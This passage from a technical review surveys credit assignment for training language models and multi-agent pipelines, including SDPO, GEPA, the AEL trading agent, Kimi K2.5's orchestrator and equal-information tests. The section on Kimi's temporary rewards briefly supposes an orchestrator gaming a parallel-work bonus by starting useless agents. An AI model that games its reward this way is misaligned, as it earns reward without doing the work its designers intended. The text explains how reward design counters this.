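Across the three sets of experiments, GRPO's average varies by 12 points and SDPO's by only 6, so the size of SDPO's lead depends mostly on how well GRPO did. In biology, for example, GRPO reached 59.9% in the first set, 29.4% in the second and 51.0% in the third. The researchers trained for different lengths of time, and only those behind the first two sets reported the best score reached during training, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a well-tuned outcome reward comes close to SDPO on these tasks.

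SDPO also did more damage to other abilities. After training on one of the four sciences, the model's average accuracy on the other four tasks fell by 7 to 17 points with SDPO but rose by about 1 point with GRPO. After training on tool use, however, it rose slightly with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on programming and tested general knowledge, writing and following instructions.

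Adhinarta and colleagues found a different problem with a related method for mathematics, in which the model rereads its answer alongside a reference solution. Removing the solution hardly changed the model's predictions. Most of the improvement came from letting the rereading model use its "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, while the learner answered directly. The learner was picking up behavior the model already had.

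Several newer methods combine the two signals. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) trains on correct answers with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO when feedback is available. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) combines outcome rewards with self-distillation and reports better results than GRPO on every benchmark it used. The method gradually reduces the feedback's influence so that the model keeps exploring different answers.

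*I-SDPO* (2026) also uses the feedback less as the model improves. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, most of what the model can learn comes from the feedback. Once a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the reward can distinguish them without relying on the model's interpretation of the feedback. I-SDPO averaged 70.3% on science questions, compared with 65.7% for SDPO and 56.7% for GRPO.

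## Pipelines and teams of language-model agents

Written criticism helps a single model because the model that reads it is also the one that changes. Many systems instead divide a job among several parts. A research assistant might use one model call to write search queries, a search engine to find documents and another model call to write the answer. Each model call has its own prompt and sees only part of what the others saw. If the final answer gets a score of 0, the query, the search engine or the answer writer may be at fault.

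### The final score for every module

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) extended GRPO to such pipelines. Multi-module GRPO runs the pipeline several times on the same input and gives each run's final score to every model call in it. It then groups calls to the same module at the same point, such as each run's second call to the query writer, and calculates advantages within each group. If two of four runs succeed, every call in a successful run gets an advantage of +1 and every call in a failed run gets −1. An excellent query therefore gets −1 if the answer writer later misreads the document that the query found.

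Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the prompts within a group can differ, because earlier modules have produced different material. Suppose the answer writer succeeds 90% of the time when the search has found the key document and 10% of the time when it hasn't, and half the searches find it. The answer writer's advantage then averages +0.8 with the document and −0.8 without it, a gap that comes from the search rather than the writing. Like a poor baseline in REINFORCE, this gap adds noise but doesn't bias learning.

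Some runs also stop early or skip a module, which leaves a gap in the group. The method can fill the gap by copying another call in the group, along with that call's reward.

Ziems and colleagues tested multi-module GRPO on three tasks with two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which have 8 billion weights each. One pipeline sorted bank customers' messages by topic, one checked claims by searching for several documents in turn, and one consulted an outside model without revealing private information. The method improved on the original models by 7% on average. All the modules shared one set of trainable weights, so what one module learned could help or harm the others.

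### Rewriting prompts from a record of the run

A run also leaves a written record, or trace, containing each module's input, reasoning and output. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use this record to improve the modules' prompts, leaving the weights alone. GEPA repeats these steps:

1. It picks an existing version of the pipeline and one module, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the pipeline on a few tasks and collects the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
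3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the chosen module's prompt.
4. GEPA runs the same tasks again. If the average score rises, it keeps the new version and tests it on a larger set.

To choose a version in step 1, GEPA finds the best score on each validation task and favours versions that achieve it on many tasks. A version that is best on only a few tasks can therefore still be chosen, and its prompts may contain a lesson that the best overall version lacks.

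In one pipeline, a module had to write a second search query after a first search. Its original prompt only named its inputs and output. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed, guidance that a reward of 0 could not have conveyed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question asked about the wider region, the module should search for the region.

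Agrawal and colleagues describe the reading step as implicit credit assignment. However, GEPA chooses the module by rotation, so the language model doesn't have to decide which module was at fault, only to explain how the chosen module's prompt could have contributed. Much of the structural credit assignment happens in the step 4 test, which compares the pipeline's scores with the new and old prompts while the other prompts stay the same, much like a difference reward. If the fault lay in another module, the new prompt usually won't raise the score, and GEPA will discard it.

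With Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6% across six tasks, and by up to 20%. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions, protecting private information and answering questions that need several searches. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the pipeline per task, while GEPA used as few as about 700, or 35 times fewer. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser that uses scores to search for good combinations of instructions and examples. Across both models tested, GEPA's total gain was 13% and MIPROv2's was 5.6%.

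The comparison with GRPO changes two things at once, because GEPA uses text instead of a score alone and adjusts prompts instead of weights. The comparison with MIPROv2 is better evidence for the value of the text because GEPA and MIPROv2 both adjust prompts, although they also search differently.

The later experiments by Ziems and colleagues suggest that adjusting prompts and adjusting weights are complementary. Optimising the prompts with MIPROv2 and then training the weights with multi-module GRPO improved on the original models by 11%, on MIPROv2 alone by 5% and on multi-module GRPO alone by 3%. Training the weights alone was thus slightly better on average than optimising the prompts alone, though not in every comparison. GEPA's large lead over GRPO therefore doesn't show that a pipeline should learn only through its prompts. Because the combined experiments used MIPROv2 instead of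 GEPA, they did not test how much weight training would add to GEPA's prompts.

### A trading agent that did best with uniform credit

Neither method gives each module a numerical share of the score. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a trading agent made of three modules. A planner turned evidence into decisions, a set of 12 tools supplied prices, accounts and risk estimates, and a memory stored earlier episodes. Each episode lasted one trading hour, in which the agent divided a portfolio among ten stocks and cash. The agent learned for 140 episodes. The researchers then used 40 for validation, froze the agent and tested it on 28 more.

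The researchers defined four kinds of credit:

- **Uniform credit** gives every module the same outcome score.
- **Structural credit** checks each module's own record. For the tools, it is the number of correct signals minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. For the memory, it is the fraction of retrieved entries that proved useful.
- **Counterfactual credit** is a difference reward that replaces the module with a default.
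- **Shapley credit** is the module's Shapley value, calculated from the scores of all eight combinations of modules.

The paper reports results for structural, counterfactual and Shapley credit only in combination, weighted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and averaged with the outcome score. In another scheme, a language model judges each module. In one example, the portfolio lost 0.31% in an hour because the planner had bought too many technology shares despite a risk tool's warning. The language model gave the planner a score of −0.6, the tools +0.3 and the memory +0.4. Shapley credit could not have shown that the planner ignored a correct warning from a tool.

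The table shows the Sharpe ratio averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return divided by its standard deviation, scaled up to a year.

| Credit | Main comparison | Before bug fixes | After bug fixes, according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| Structural, counterfactual and Shapley combined | 1.04 | 1.51 | −0.07 |
| Assigned by a language model | 1.49 | 1.87 | −0.53 |

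Uniform credit has the highest average in every column, and the main version of AEL uses it. But the paper attributes both the first and the last column to the corrected code, although their numbers don't match. A later version of the paper warns that configurations with the same name can have different scores because settings varied between sets of experiments.

The paper gives the results of individual runs only for the code before the fixes, and they make the ranking look less reliable. Uniform credit averaged 0.45 higher than the combined method, but one of the five runs accounted for more than three-quarters of the total difference. Credit from a language model beat uniform credit in three of the five runs and had a lower average only because it did very badly in one.

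The test also covered only 28 hourly returns. The researchers count 1,008 trading hours in a year, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about √(1008/28) = 6. The differences between versions can be estimated more precisely than this because all the versions traded in the same 28 hours, but extra random seeds don't add market data. Finer credit did not help in these experiments, but they are too small to show that it does harm.

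Xu and colleagues blame noise and lack of data. The program calculated Shapley credit only every 80 episodes, which allowed at most two estimates. If having so few estimates were the main problem, more frequent ones should have helped. But when the researchers tried every 40 episodes, before the bug fixes, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.29. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because two noisy estimates may be no better than one.

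Uniform credit may also have led because there was little credit to divide. In the main version of AEL, the planner and the tools are fixed, and only the choice of memory-retrieval policy adapts to the score. The agent starts with five policies and gradually favours those with better outcomes. With only one module learning, the outcome score is already the right basis for comparing policies, and finer credit can only reduce the noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because uniform credit also led in the experiments before the bug fixes, when the agent's choice of tools was adapting too.

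Letting more modules learn made the main version worse. Its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.41 when the agent also learned which planner to use and to 0.43 when it learned which tools to use. With 12 tools and ten shares, the agent had to learn 120 separate estimates from only about 17 results each, a shortage of data that more accurate credit assignment would not have fixed.

AEL's best version did use rich feedback, in the form of text. After each group of episodes, a language model read summaries of the results, the accuracy of each tool and information about the market. It then wrote an explanation that went into the prompt for later decisions. Adding this step raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.68 to 2.13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

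A test on customer-support tickets provided stronger evidence. Market-style learning from scores can only favour policies that the agent already has, but the language model could write a new retrieval policy when none of the existing ones was suitable. In the part of the test that needed a new policy, this raised accuracy from 68.5% to 88.5%.

### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also limited the number of parts that learn when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide a job among up to 100 subordinate agents. An orchestrator decides when to start an agent and what to ask it to do. Only the orchestrator learns in this stage of training, while the subordinate agents are frozen.

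Suppose an agent returns the wrong sales figure. The orchestrator may have asked an unclear question, or the agent may have misread a clear one. If both were learning from the final score, the agent could abandon a good way of searching because the question was unclear. Freezing the agents makes them part of the orchestrator's environment, so credit no longer has to be divided between the orchestrator and the agents. The orchestrator also doesn't have to adapt to agents that keep changing. However, the agents don't improve at their own work, and the orchestrator may learn habits that suit only these agents' weaknesses.

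Freezing leaves the temporal problem in place, because the orchestrator makes many decisions before the job ends. The orchestrator also has to explore, because if it always works alone, it never finds out what delegating would have achieved. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points out that the orchestrator can't estimate the effect of starting an agent from experience unless it sometimes starts one and sometimes doesn't in comparable situations.

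Moonshot therefore adds two temporary rewards. In Zhang's account, the orchestrator receives

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish,

where r_perf is the result of the task, r_parallel rewards work done in parallel and r_finish rewards agents that complete their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Suppose the orchestrator earns a reward of 0.60 when it works alone, 0.55 when it delegates badly and 0.75 when it delegates well. Without extra rewards, it would learn from its early attempts to stop delegating. A bonus of 0.10 for parallel work raises the reward for bad delegation to 0.65, which gives the orchestrator time to improve. But the orchestrator could also do all the work itself, start a few useless agents and earn 0.70. The reward for finished assignments makes this strategy less attractive, and once both bonuses are gone, the strategy earns no more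 than working alone.

Moonshot also measures the length of a job in critical steps, counting only the longest branch when agents work in parallel. Four agents that take 10 steps each add 10 to the count. If one takes 37 steps and the other three take one each, they add 37, so splitting off trivial tasks saves almost nothing.

Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, Kimi's bonuses do not cancel out, so Moonshot has to remove them to restore the original goal. Even then, the orchestrator may keep a habit it learned earlier if it no longer tries the alternatives. The best schedule for removing the bonuses is unclear. Zhang reports that Moonshot has not published its schedule, and found no work that gives a principled way to choose one.

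### Denser rewards or stronger credit methods

Zhang's survey, which covers 84 works up to May 2026, proposes that rewards and credit methods can substitute for each other. When the only reward comes at the end of a long job, the credit method must estimate how much each agent, message or decision contributed. Rewards along the way leave less for it to estimate. Zhang's explanation for why both kinds of system can perform well is that they divide the same total work differently between rewards and credit methods.

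This is exactly right in simple cases. In the delivery trip, where 20 decisions each add 0 or 1 to the score, a trainer who grades each decision separately gets the same number as a credit method that subtracts the contributions of the other 19 from the total. Shaping with a perfect potential also gives the same number as a perfect critic's prediction error.

Outside such cases, the two approaches need different knowledge, and a designer may have only one kind. Someone must know which documents the pipeline needed to find in order to reward a search query. A credit method needs a good model or extra runs with a different query to estimate the query's contribution from the final score.

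A reward for parallel work can change the goal, as happened with the useless agents, whereas a poor estimate of each agent's contribution can misdirect credit even when the goal is right. Zhang presents the idea as an informal way to organise research and offers no proof. Zhang also notes that reported gains over baseline tend to be smaller for systems with elaborate rewards than for those with sparse ones, but cautions that the experiments are not comparable.

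The pipelines and teams described here fit the idea only partly. Kimi's temporary rewards are a clear case of denser rewards, but freezing the agents reduces the number of parts that need credit, without making the reward denser or the credit method stronger. AEL's main version does the same by fixing the planner and the tools.

GEPA is hard to classify because the error messages it collects work like a richer reward, while the model that reads them assigns the credit. Neither would be much use without the other. Multi-module GRPO has a sparse reward and a weak credit method, but it improved short pipelines. It might struggle with a job of 1,500 steps, the scale Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. In a job that long, a single message such as "this plan won't work" may decide the result, but a shared score gives it the same credit as routine messages. Of the works in Zhang's survey, only one estimates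 what would have happened without a particular message.

### Is the credit signal new information?

A more detailed signal may also just repackage information the learner already had. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026) developed a way to check this in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*. They studied a trading system with separate modules for forecasting prices, controlling risk and carrying out orders. The full system also includes a language model, but the experiments used small neural networks in its place.

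In their equal-information control, the researchers first specify what each learner can observe and when. They then give an ordinary learner the same records as the learner that uses the credit method, and let it reconstruct the credit signal. If the ordinary learner learns just as well, the credit method has added no information. Finally, they test both learners on results chosen in advance, such as profit and risk, and on each module's own errors.

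One experiment tested a scheduler that divided training updates between two modules, one that predicted price movements and one that predicted trading costs. The scheduler used credit signals to give more updates to the module with the larger recent errors. An ordinary learner calculated the same errors directly from the data it was already training on. The two learners gave identical results in all 24 main pairs of simulated runs.

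If both learners start with the same weights and random numbers and receive the same data in the same order, they make the same first update and, by induction, the same later updates. The credit signal was a new name for errors that the ordinary learner could already calculate. The scheduler also did not reliably do better than giving both modules equal numbers of updates.

By this standard, the comparison between GEPA and GRPO was unequal, since GEPA had access to error messages and traces that GRPO reduced to a score. GEPA's advantage may still be real and useful, but it reflects both the extra information and the method. A test with equal information would also give this text to the method that trains the weights, for example by extending self-distillation to a pipeline.

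### Better predictions and worse results

In another experiment, Chistiakov and Yanovich changed what the trading-cost module had to predict. The ordinary version predicted the net outcome of an order. The other version predicted its shortfall, meaning how much worse the order did than an ideal trade at the starting price. For a purchase,

net outcome = price change − shortfall.

Both versions had the same information, because either quantity can be calculated from the other once the price change is known. Training on the shortfall reduced the average error in predicting it from 5.29 to 4.40 hundredths of a percent when both price behaviour and trading conditions changed during the test. But when the researchers used the predictions to calculate the net outcome, its average error rose from 6.20 to 6.43.

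Suppose, for example, that the price rises by 10 and the shortfall is 4, so the net outcome is 6. The system predicts a rise of 13 and a shortfall of 3. Its shortfall prediction is off by only 1, but its predicted net outcome is 13 − 3 = 10, which is off by 4. A module trained to predict the net outcome directly might do better, even if its implied estimate of the shortfall were worse.

The shortfall version had a lower combined error for price changes and shortfall in all four market conditions, but the researchers could not show in any of them that it predicted the net outcome acceptably well. An ordinary learner that calculated the shortfall from its own records learned exactly the same weights as the shortfall version in all 160 main pairs of runs, so the improvement came from choosing a different quantity to predict rather than from extra information.

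The third experiment tested whether detailed feedback led to better decisions. A critic had four outputs, for profit, losses from the portfolio's peak, amount of trading and risk. One version of the critic was trained to make each output accurate, and the other to make only their sum accurate. The actor that chose the investments used the sum in both cases, and both versions had the same networks and starting weights.

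If δ₁ to δ₄ are the prediction errors for the four parts, the two losses are

detailed feedback: ½ Σ δᵢ²
total only: ½ (Σ δᵢ)².

Suppose two of the errors are +3 and −3 and the others are 0. The detailed loss is ½(9 + 9) = 9, so the critic changes its weights. The errors cancel in the total, so the loss for the total is 0 and the actor already has the right number. The detailed version uses some of its limited capacity to correct errors that don't affect the decision.

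In the market conditions where risk changed, the detailed version did worse over 30 pairs of runs. Its return after a penalty for risk was lower, its largest fall from a peak was 1.5 percentage points deeper, and its net return was 1.45 points lower. Across all conditions, it also did worse than a rule that aimed to keep a quarter of the money in each of two assets. Chistiakov and Yanovich suggest that noisy targets for the separate parts may have distorted what the critic learned. They did not test this explanation, and the detailed feedback also changed the size and direction of the updates. The markets were simulated. The critic had only 468 weights, and a larger one might learn all four parts without losing accuracy on the total.

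An older test of the full trading system on historical data had looked far more successful, turning 100,000 units of money into more than 3.1 million. But the field that should have identified the system's configuration was blank in all 347 trade records, and the surviving files don't show which modules took part. Chistiakov and Yanovich therefore could not determine which part of the system deserved credit for the profit.
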